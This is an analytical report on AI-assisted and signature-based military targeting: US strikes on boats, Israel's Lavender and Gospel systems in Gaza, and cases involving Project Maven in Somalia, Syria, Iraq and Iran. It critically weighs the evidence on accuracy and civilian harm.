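In May 2013 Obama announced limits on strikes outside war zones. The government had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The target also had to pose a "continuing and imminent threat" to Americans, and capture had to be unfeasible. These standards seem to presuppose a known target, but they did not end signature strikes. The attack that killed Weinstein and Lo Porto came 20 months later, and an official quoted by Good Morning America echoed the new standard, saying there had been "near certainty" that the compound held no non-combatants.

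President Trump replaced Obama's rules in 2017. His version no longer required an imminent threat or high-level review of individual strikes, but generally kept the near-certainty standard for civilians. President Biden tightened the rules in October 2022 and required the president's approval to add a suspect to the target list. *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* describes signature strikes as "largely phased out".

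The second Trump administration then loosened the rules again. According to press reports in February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids outside war zones and widened the range of people they could target. The reports relied on unnamed officials and did not make clear how much a commander must know about a target's identity. Officials have told Congress that they don't need to know who is on board in the campaign against boats.

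### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. By the end of October 2025 it had acknowledged 14 strikes that killed 61 people. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that a strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people and was the 73rd the government had disclosed. Another on 5 December killed two people and brought the total to at least 248 dead, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). Counts differ slightly, as the news agency UPI had already reported 249 deaths before the 5 December strike.

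The military's public explanation of how it chooses boats is short and hardly varies. After each of the last two strikes, US Southern Command announced that it had hit a fast boat on "established narco-trafficking routes" and that "confirmed intelligence" had shown the boat was involved in trafficking. Deccan Chronicle's *US Military Kills 6 in Strike on Alleged Drug Boat in Caribbean* (2026) notes that most of the military's statements mention known smuggling routes. An announcement quoted by Sobhan (2025), in *US strike on alleged drug boat in Pacific kills four*, included the stronger claim that intelligence had confirmed narcotics on board. Southern Command named no source for that intelligence, and Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) reports that the command gave no evidence of drugs after the 5 December strike.

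The route is therefore the only part of the signature that outsiders can assess. Its strength as evidence depends on how many innocent boats take the same route. Undisclosed intelligence, such as an informant's tip about a particular cargo, could be far stronger evidence, but nobody outside the government can tell how often the military has such intelligence.

Officials do not always know who is aboard the boats they strike. After attending a Pentagon briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told The Intercept (2025) that officials said they did not need to "positively identify individuals on the vessels" and only had to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate. According to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*, that connection could be "as much as three hops away".

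If a hop means a contact, and everybody has 50 contacts with no overlap, a gang member has 50 people at one hop, 2,450 at two and about 120,000 at three. Real contacts overlap, which lowers the figure, and the Pentagon may count hops differently or also require other evidence. But in a fishing town where smugglers live, most residents would probably be within three hops of a smuggler.

The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that several of the dead, men from Venezuela's Paria peninsula, had been running drugs. They included fishermen and labourers who earned at least $500 a trip, and residents denied that they were "narco-terrorists". The family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian who was also killed, denies that he was smuggling. According to TribLive, the family's petition to the Americas' main human rights body says that the military bombed his fishing boat on 15 September 2025.

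Very few people have survived to give their own account. After the first strike, on 2 September 2025, the military attacked again and killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. People familiar with the matter told PBS that the stated reason was to sink the vessel. Two men survived a strike on 16 October, and the United States sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there, but his release doesn't establish what the boat was carrying.

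OPB's *U.S. military says strikes on 3 boats in the eastern Pacific Ocean* (2025) reports that Trump has called the strikes a necessary escalation to keep drugs out of the United States. His administration says that the country is in an "armed conflict" with the cartels and, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), relies on the legal authority that the Bush administration used after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jacobs says that there is no such conflict and that the strikes, which she calls "just murder", would be illegal even if Congress authorised them.

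The legal argument matters more for the boat strikes than it did in Pakistan, because trafficking is itself the reason for the attacks. At Datta Khel, the behaviour was supposed to show that the men were fighters, and the strike was wrong to the extent that they weren't. Human Rights Watch had already considered a similar claim in Yemen, where an official described the people killed in the wedding convoy as smugglers and arms dealers. It answered that such people are not directly participating in hostilities and so are not lawful targets. On that view, the military had no right to kill the boat crews, even if it was correct about the cargo of every boat it sank.

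After a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, it is hard to check whether the suspicion was right, because the cargo usually sinks. When a coastguard crew boards a suspicious boat, it can see whether there are drugs on board, and the results of many searches show how often such suspicions are wrong.

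## What is known about Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza?

About two weeks into the war that began on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants. They concluded that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. Abraham (2024) reported this in *‘Lavender’* for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call.

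Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), an interview with The New Yorker, he said that all six had used programs like Lavender, that only one was fairly senior, and that most were critical of what the army had asked them to do. Israeli law required him to submit the article to the military censor and forbids him to reveal what the censor cut. For a December 2024 investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, the Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them also anonymous. They supported much of Abraham's account but described more varied checks. The Israeli military confirms that Lavender exists but disputes nearly everything else about it.

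### Three tools with different jobs

Lavender scores people, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other objects as targets, and "Where's Daddy?" signals when a tracked person arrives somewhere, usually at home.

The Gospel is the best documented of the three because the military used to advertise it. In a blog post on 2 November 2023, the military said the army's Directorate of Targets was using the Gospel to produce targets rapidly, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The Washington Post reports that the military announced the same day that the tool had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine generated 100 a day.

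Former officers told the Post that the Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. Some look for tiny changes in years of satellite images of the same land, which might indicate a new tunnel or a buried rocket launcher. This is the closest thing reported from Gaza to anomaly detection in the strict sense, because the software compares each piece of land with its own past. A farmer's new well would also be a change, and an analyst is supposed to distinguish it from a tunnel or launcher.

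Much less is known about "Where's Daddy?". The officers Abraham interviewed said that such programs tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home, often at night, when the family was there too. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function, but did not confirm any other technical details. One of the officers said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

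The claims about these tools rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests objects for analysts to examine | Official statements |
| The Gospel helped the military hit 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023 | Military press release |
| In 2021 a tool rated people in Gaza by their likeness to known militants | Recorded lecture and slides by an Israeli intelligence officer |
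| Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 | Unnamed officers |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers; the military denies having a kill list |
| A manual check found about 90% of marked people correct | Unnamed officers |
| A review took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer |

### Learning from a list of suspects

Human Rights Watch inferred Lavender's method from the February 2023 lecture listed in the table. The speaker, introduced as "Col. Yoav", headed data science and AI at Unit 8200 and described a tool "for finding new terrorists". He said it had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. He also said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, while "people of flesh and blood" made the decisions.

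Ordinary supervised learning needs examples of both militants and civilians, but an army has no list of people it has investigated and cleared. In positive-unlabelled learning, the software first learns to tell people on the list of suspects from everyone else. It then has to allow for the militants whom the army hasn't found yet. If the list is a random sample of all militants, the correction is a single division:

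chance of being a militant = chance of being on the list ÷ share of all militants on the list

Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 people have the same pattern of calls and travel, and 5 of them are on the list. Someone with this pattern has a 10% chance of being on the list, but their chance of being a militant depends on how complete the list is, even though the phone records are the same. If the list contains a quarter of all militants, that chance is 40%, so 20 of the 50 are militants. If it contains half of them, 10 are. If it is complete, the 45 people who aren't on it are all innocent.

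The software can rank people even when nobody knows how complete its list of known militants is, but calculating how many of the highest-ranked people are militants requires an estimate from outside the data. This is one reason for Human Rights Watch's complaint about guesswork. The list is also unlikely to be a random sample of militants, because it contains those whom surveillance found. The software therefore learns to recognise militants like them, and it may give a careful militant who leaves few traces a lower score than a shopkeeper who talks to many people.

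Outside experts disagree about whether Lavender works this way. Emelie Andersin calls it supervised learning in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott supposes that people list the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds residents who have them. Human Rights Watch has better evidence because it relies on the officer's own presentation, but he did not call the tool Lavender. The Post dates Lavender's development to 2020, which would fit a tool first used in 2021.

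Whatever the method, the results depend on who is in the training data. Someone who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that this data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". Rescue workers take calls at all hours and drive towards explosions. Software trained to associate this behaviour with militants will give high scores to other rescue workers and to civilians who use their phones in similar ways.

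### Features that war makes common

The best-known examples of Lavender's features are being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Abraham took them from Yossi Sariel's 2021 book, which does not name Lavender. Three people later told the Post that these factors, and being named in Hamas files, could raise a person's score in Lavender itself.

Sharing a chat group with a militant would be a weak clue even in peacetime. An Israeli intelligence database from 2025 lists 47,653 active members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. That is about 2% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A chat group of 50 residents chosen at random would have about a 65% chance of including at least one listed member. Real groups aren't random, and militants probably cluster in some of them, but a group where neighbours on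 a street share news about water deliveries could easily include one.

Changes of address stopped being a useful sign of militancy almost as soon as the war began. Darin and colleagues estimate that, at the peak of displacement, 70% of people in Gaza were away from their home region. Suppose that before the war 10% of militants and 1% of civilians moved often, making frequent moves ten times as common among militants. If the war raised those figures to 90% and 75%, frequent moves would be only 1.2 times as common among militants, and software that still used the old weighting would treat most of the population as suspicious.

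The software can also follow the wrong person when a phone changes hands. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one of Abraham's sources said, and described people losing their phones or giving them to a friend or a wife. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and that the air force would then bomb that person at home with his family.

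The officers also listed other people whom Lavender had wrongly marked:

- police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants
- relatives of militants
- residents with the same name and nickname as a militant
- people using a device that had once belonged to one

Better behavioural data might help the software distinguish a policeman from a fighter, but it wouldn't help a man who shares a fighter's name. The software has attached the fighter's record to him, so the score may accurately describe the fighter.

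The military also used phones to estimate how many civilians remained in an area. Human Rights Watch describes a map, based on tracking over a million phones, that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each by how many of its residents had left. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. He said they divided the number of people in the district, estimated from phones connected to a nearby mast, by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier, stunned by how crude this was, pointed out that it ignored dead batteries and children without phones. In a district of 4,000 people, for example, 900 connected phones would give 22.5%, but if only half of the people still there had a working phone, the true figure would be 45%.

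### A movable threshold

Before the war, the army targeted only senior commanders in their family homes. According to Abraham's sources, officers had to establish that the person was a commander, where he lived, how to track him and when he was at home. They could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, was a legitimate target for such attacks. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to Lavender, which it had previously used only as an aid.

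B. said the number of people Lavender marked reached 37,000 at its peak but "changed all the time", depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. On days when the army ran short of targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. When the definition was broad, Lavender started to mark police officers and civil defence workers, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs".

The figure of 37,000 isn't implausible as a count of militants, since it is smaller than the number of names in the later intelligence database. The length of the list therefore doesn't show that it was full of civilians, but the officers' estimate of the error rate suggests that it contained many. Staff checked only people whom Lavender had marked, so the reported 10% is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly. Applied to all 37,000, that rate would mean about 3,700 people who did not belong to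 Hamas, though a sample checked at one threshold can't establish the rate at a lower one.

Accounts differ on how carefully officers checked each name. The figure of 20 seconds comes from B., who said he spent about that long confirming that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. Neither group's military wing has women in its ranks, so a woman's voice meant the machine had made a mistake. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. Abraham told The New Yorker that some junior officers found the rule so outrageous that they checked more than it required.

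The Post's sources said that vetting recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. The army usually required two pieces of human intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any such intelligence. Another person confirmed that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. Two news organisations have now reported the male-only check, but the 20-second check may describe the work of only one officer or unit.

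It is also unclear how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. An officer called E. told Abraham that it took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. was right, it ended at about the time the other officers say the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender. Abraham thinks the practice was extremely prevalent for the first two months. He attributes its decline to American pressure and the destruction of most of the homes to which the software had linked people.

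Some of the officers defended the system. One said that a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time, and that in war one has to accept the machine's margin of error. An officer identified as B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. It is reasonable to worry about soldiers' judgment in October 2023, but they still decided how many errors to accept and how many bystanders to kill.

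### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its fullest response in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024). It calls two claims "completely false": that the tools autonomously select targets, and that the military uses them to strike targets in violation of international law. It describes the Gospel as software that fuses data and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says a person's inclusion in Lavender "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify him as a terrorist.

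Under the IDF's stated procedure, a human analyst identifies each target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF argues that the tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors.

Most of the statement concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what people did, so both accounts can be true. The statement doesn't mention scores, the 90% check or the length of reviews.

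In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. This denial is hard to reconcile with a Unit 8200 officer's lecture on a tool for finding new terrorists. The lecture was about 2021, so the military could have stopped using the tool since then, but it hasn't said so.

Officials have since disclosed a little more. In September 2026, after the documentary *NAZA* (the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage) had revived the controversy, unnamed security officials spoke to the Israeli news site Ynet. *The Technology at the Centre of the NAZA Storm*, a Hebrew article by Ben Kimon (2026), reports that they acknowledged the military uses algorithms to "incriminate" targets, the army's term for establishing that someone is a militant. They insisted that at least two people are involved before any attack. A senior military official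 dismissed the film's claim that officers had approved a strike expected to kill 500 bystanders, and said the limits reached only a few tens. Abraham's sources had described approvals for strikes expected to kill more than 100.

### Aids or target machines

Some analysts accept much of the military's technical description of its systems but still hold the military responsible for what followed. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the army built the tools to help analysts and then, in the rage after 7 October, used them to validate targets. The IDF announced that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time to review them. Each lawyer would have had less than 17 minutes per target, even without breaks.

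Cox, a former American military lawyer, objected strongly in the comments below the article. He pointed out that not every target needs a lawyer's review, that intelligence and operations staff are supposed to work closely together, and that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed. He thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the IDF had used technology to improve its targeting while caring about the law. His first point seriously weakens the calculation about lawyers. The pace of those first days is also poor evidence about AI, because the air force was still working through a bank of targets that analysts had compiled over years.

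The army's bank of approved targets soon ran low. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. The army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, but by 10 November it said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that the tools made possible the destruction politicians already wanted, and made it look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The essay is openly polemical, but it gives the same order of events as the officers Abraham cites, who said that the army first widened the definition of a target and then needed software to fill the list.

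Noah Sylvia, a military analyst, reaches a similar conclusion in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. He thinks machine learning could help analysts identify targets more accurately, but that the IDF used it to find more targets faster. He cautions that nobody can fully verify the reporting unless the IDF gives access to its systems. He blames any failure of accuracy on human choices alone. This understates the software's role, since a different design might not have confused a man with the previous owner of his phone. But a careful analyst could have caught many of these mistakes before anyone dropped a bomb.

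### Faces, slang and Lebanon

Later reporting describes a wider range of tools, several of which can misidentify harmless people or things. Unit 8200 has used face recognition, including Google Photos, to look for wanted people at checkpoints in Gaza. Andersin cites whistleblowers who said that the technology wrongly identified civilians as militants, which led to arrests and interrogations. The Post reports that soldiers also compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the person was still an active member.

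Language software had trouble with context. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and an early system couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit later found that some Arabic-language tools failed to interpret important slang. Meanwhile, Unit 8200 was cutting its Arabic specialists and hiring engineers. By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of its workforce. Ben Kimon says reservists employed by Google, Microsoft and Meta also worked with the unit on new AI projects, through a centre that became known as the Studio.

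There is little evidence on Lebanon. The Post reports that the unit's target bank covered Hezbollah as well as Hamas, and that the military had invested in cloud computing to run its algorithms quickly in an expected war with Hezbollah. PressTV's *Israeli command system identified 850,000 targets during Gaza and Lebanon wars* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms manufacturer. PressTV is Iranian state media, and Elbit has a commercial interest in the claim. If the figure is genuine, it probably counts everything the system detected, since it is more than 50 times the number of targets Israel said it attacked in the first five weeks in Gaza.

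### The database of dead fighters

In 2025 journalists obtained figures from the intelligence database that lists 47,653 active militants. Military intelligence compiled the names from the armed groups' own documents, according to *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. By May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so the listed militants made up about 17% of the dead.

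The other 83% may not all have been civilians, because the database leaves out militants whom Israel killed but couldn't name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. But the ministry's total probably left out many deaths, which could make the civilian share higher. The military did not dispute the findings at first. Three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, without providing others.

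Israeli leaders had been claiming about twice as many dead militants as a newer database recorded. Intelligence sources attributed the higher numbers partly to an older tally by the army's Southern Command, which had no list of names and relied on reports from officers in the field. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," said one source who had accompanied the troops. The newer database links each death it records as certain to a specific piece of intelligence.

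The 83% can't be used as an error rate for Lavender. It covers everyone killed in the war, including bystanders and people who died in ground fighting or in strikes unrelated to the program. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Another gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If Lavender had marked the right man in every such house and the strikes had killed everyone inside, its false discovery share would have been zero, but 91% of the dead would still have been civilians.

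## What does the record of US AI-assisted targeting show?

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days looking for "tiny anomalies that could signal major threats". Maven's engineers built computer vision software that searched the video first and alerted an analyst when an object of interest appeared. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

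Staff now use these detections in Palantir's Maven Smart System. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Stanley says the system has more than 50,000 users.

### What the software does

The descriptions in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, and in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cover four main functions:

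| Function | What it does | Anomaly detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Finds vehicles, buildings and people in images and video | No |
| Data fusion | Combines drone, satellite, radar and communications data in one display | No |
| Pattern-of-life analysis | Examines movements and routines over time | Possibly |
| Target management | Lists and ranks targets, and suggests units and weapons to attack them | No |

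Object detection software flags things that look like the objects in its training images. It flags a lorry because it resembles the lorries in those images, even if that lorry stands in the same place every day. When Stanley mentions anomalies, he is describing what the analysts were looking for, and he doesn't say that the software measures rarity.

Shabibi lists pattern-of-life analysis among the project's aims but does not explain the method. It could involve a baseline and an anomaly score, or the software could simply plot a vehicle's past journeys for an analyst to interpret.

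An object detector can misclassify a boulder as a lorry. Even when it correctly identifies a lorry, the people using it can misjudge the driver, and this second kind of error matters most for civilians doing something unusual.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached the Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row is derived from the first two.

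| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The rise in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the rise in average deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

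The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The figures imply that about 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians before Maven, and at least 31 of 153 did after. If the true share had stayed the same, a gap of about that size would still appear roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes also changed, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there no longer had to meet Obama's near-certainty standards. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes or the harm from each one, even without Maven.

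The rule change also falls inside the "before" period. A fairer comparison would be between the nine months with looser rules but no Maven and the months just after Maven arrived. Even that would be weak, because the number of strikes that used the software is classified. A strike in 2018 counts as "after Maven" even if nobody involved had looked at a Maven detection.

It can also be hard to establish who carried out a strike in Somalia. New America, a US think tank, warns in *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, although the warning mainly concerns data for 2023. The study's two minimum death tolls add up to 104 in four years, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only declared or likely US actions.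 The study therefore probably includes strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility.

Official casualty figures are also an unreliable guide. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of attacks had caused two civilian casualties, but its internal documents listed allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone (The Intercept, 2020). The comparison is even harder to make for recent years because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025. The strike count in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) comes from the command itself.

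The Intercept's version of the study, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either, although the headline could suggest it did. The Intercept acknowledges that significant conclusions about AI's effect aren't possible because too few strikes are known to have used it.

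Maven could have contributed to the deaths by increasing the number of strikes, without making any single strike less accurate. It was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks on them, and the number of strikes more than doubled. Looser rules would also explain that increase, and the two may have reinforced each other.

### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. They had bought coffee and were eating pumpkin seeds.

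US forces directed most of their surveillance at the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the labourers' vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results.

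Maven's role became public only in 2026, and the account rests on Manson's reporting. If she is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. In a test of object detection, this would even count as a success, since people had missed the vehicle. The fatal mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat, and nothing in the published account suggests that the software made that judgement.

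A vehicle approaching a raid at night is some evidence of danger because it could be carrying reinforcements, but it could also be carrying people who live nearby and don't know about the raid. More sensitive software detects more of both, and the commander then has only moments to tell them apart. If the software hadn't detected the three men, they might well have driven home.

### A student near a parked car

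On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reconstructs the case.

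That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. The Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty in the strikes, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and sent his family a letter of condolence.

When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, Central Command first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. Both answers could be true if the investigators never examined the software, but then the first would be little evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments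 and says the assessors have not examined the technology used to select targets.

Nobody outside the military can therefore say whether software contributed to al-Rawi's death. Even if Maven did pick out the car, al-Rawi was a bystander, and the car may have been a legitimate target. Better identification of cars would not have saved him, though software that also looked for people nearby might have. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

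Recording when software was used seems feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had taken over Maven's computer vision work, and in 2025 its head at the time, Vice Admiral Whitworth, said it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed attached to a target's folder, Central Command could tell whether AI had been used, which it couldn't do in al-Rawi's case.

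### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

This error differed from the one at Barisha because no one had flagged the school for unusual behaviour. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. In the terms used for movement data, normal activity at the site had drifted without the military updating its record.

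Evidence of the change was available in satellite images, which showed new walls and a separate entrance, and in Iranian business listings, which included the school. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the relevant systems were not connected, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times.

Software that detects changes in satellite images, as some of the Gospel's algorithms reportedly do, could have helped here. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers who noticed something odd in the last day or two before the strike would normally have requested such a check, but it is unclear whether anyone did. A flag would have prompted a closer look at the site rather than an attack, so a false alarm would only have taken up some analysts'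 time.

The first reports attributed the strike to human error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that the site had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that analysts had failed to recognise the changes in the images. They said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. Klare notes that officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and called the strike "human error in wartime". Investigators did examine whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026).

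Later reports suggested that the software played a larger role. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that people had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. By late November, O'Connor was summarising the reported causes as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

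These explanations are compatible, because people can let a record go out of date and others can then trust a system that still contains it. The accounts differ on how the school got onto that day's list. Albergotti's sources describe an old list that people had built, whereas Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Both would be true if the software had drawn on the old database.

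Albergotti thinks a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and that AI probably wouldn't have made the same mistake. That's plausible, but CNN's account weakens the case for fixing the problem with more software, because if staff disregarded the alerts they already had, they might have disregarded another one.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the strike. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members who were involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command cited the investigation when it declined to tell reporters whether AI had played a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site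 of the school had been hit. As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

### Evidence for speed and accuracy

Maven seems to make targeting much faster. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports the study's main comparison, which is that the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Whitworth said the corps's team had 20 people.

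The study gives an "ultimate goal" of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he described a reduction from weeks to hours. He may have been referring to different steps, but he didn't explain how either reduction was measured.

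There is much less published evidence for accuracy. Stanley says that AI can search large datasets faster "and often more accurately" than an analyst working alone, but he gives no error rate. But according to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Manson reports that the first models also scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%.

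Those figures are old for computer vision, and Maven has probably improved since. An analyst using the software may also do better than either would alone, because the software doesn't get tired and the analyst can reject its mistakes. But Stanley's statement includes no test of either possibility. It's also unclear whether the 60% is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its identifications that were right. The distinction matters because missing a missile launcher is a very different mistake from labelling a tractor as one.

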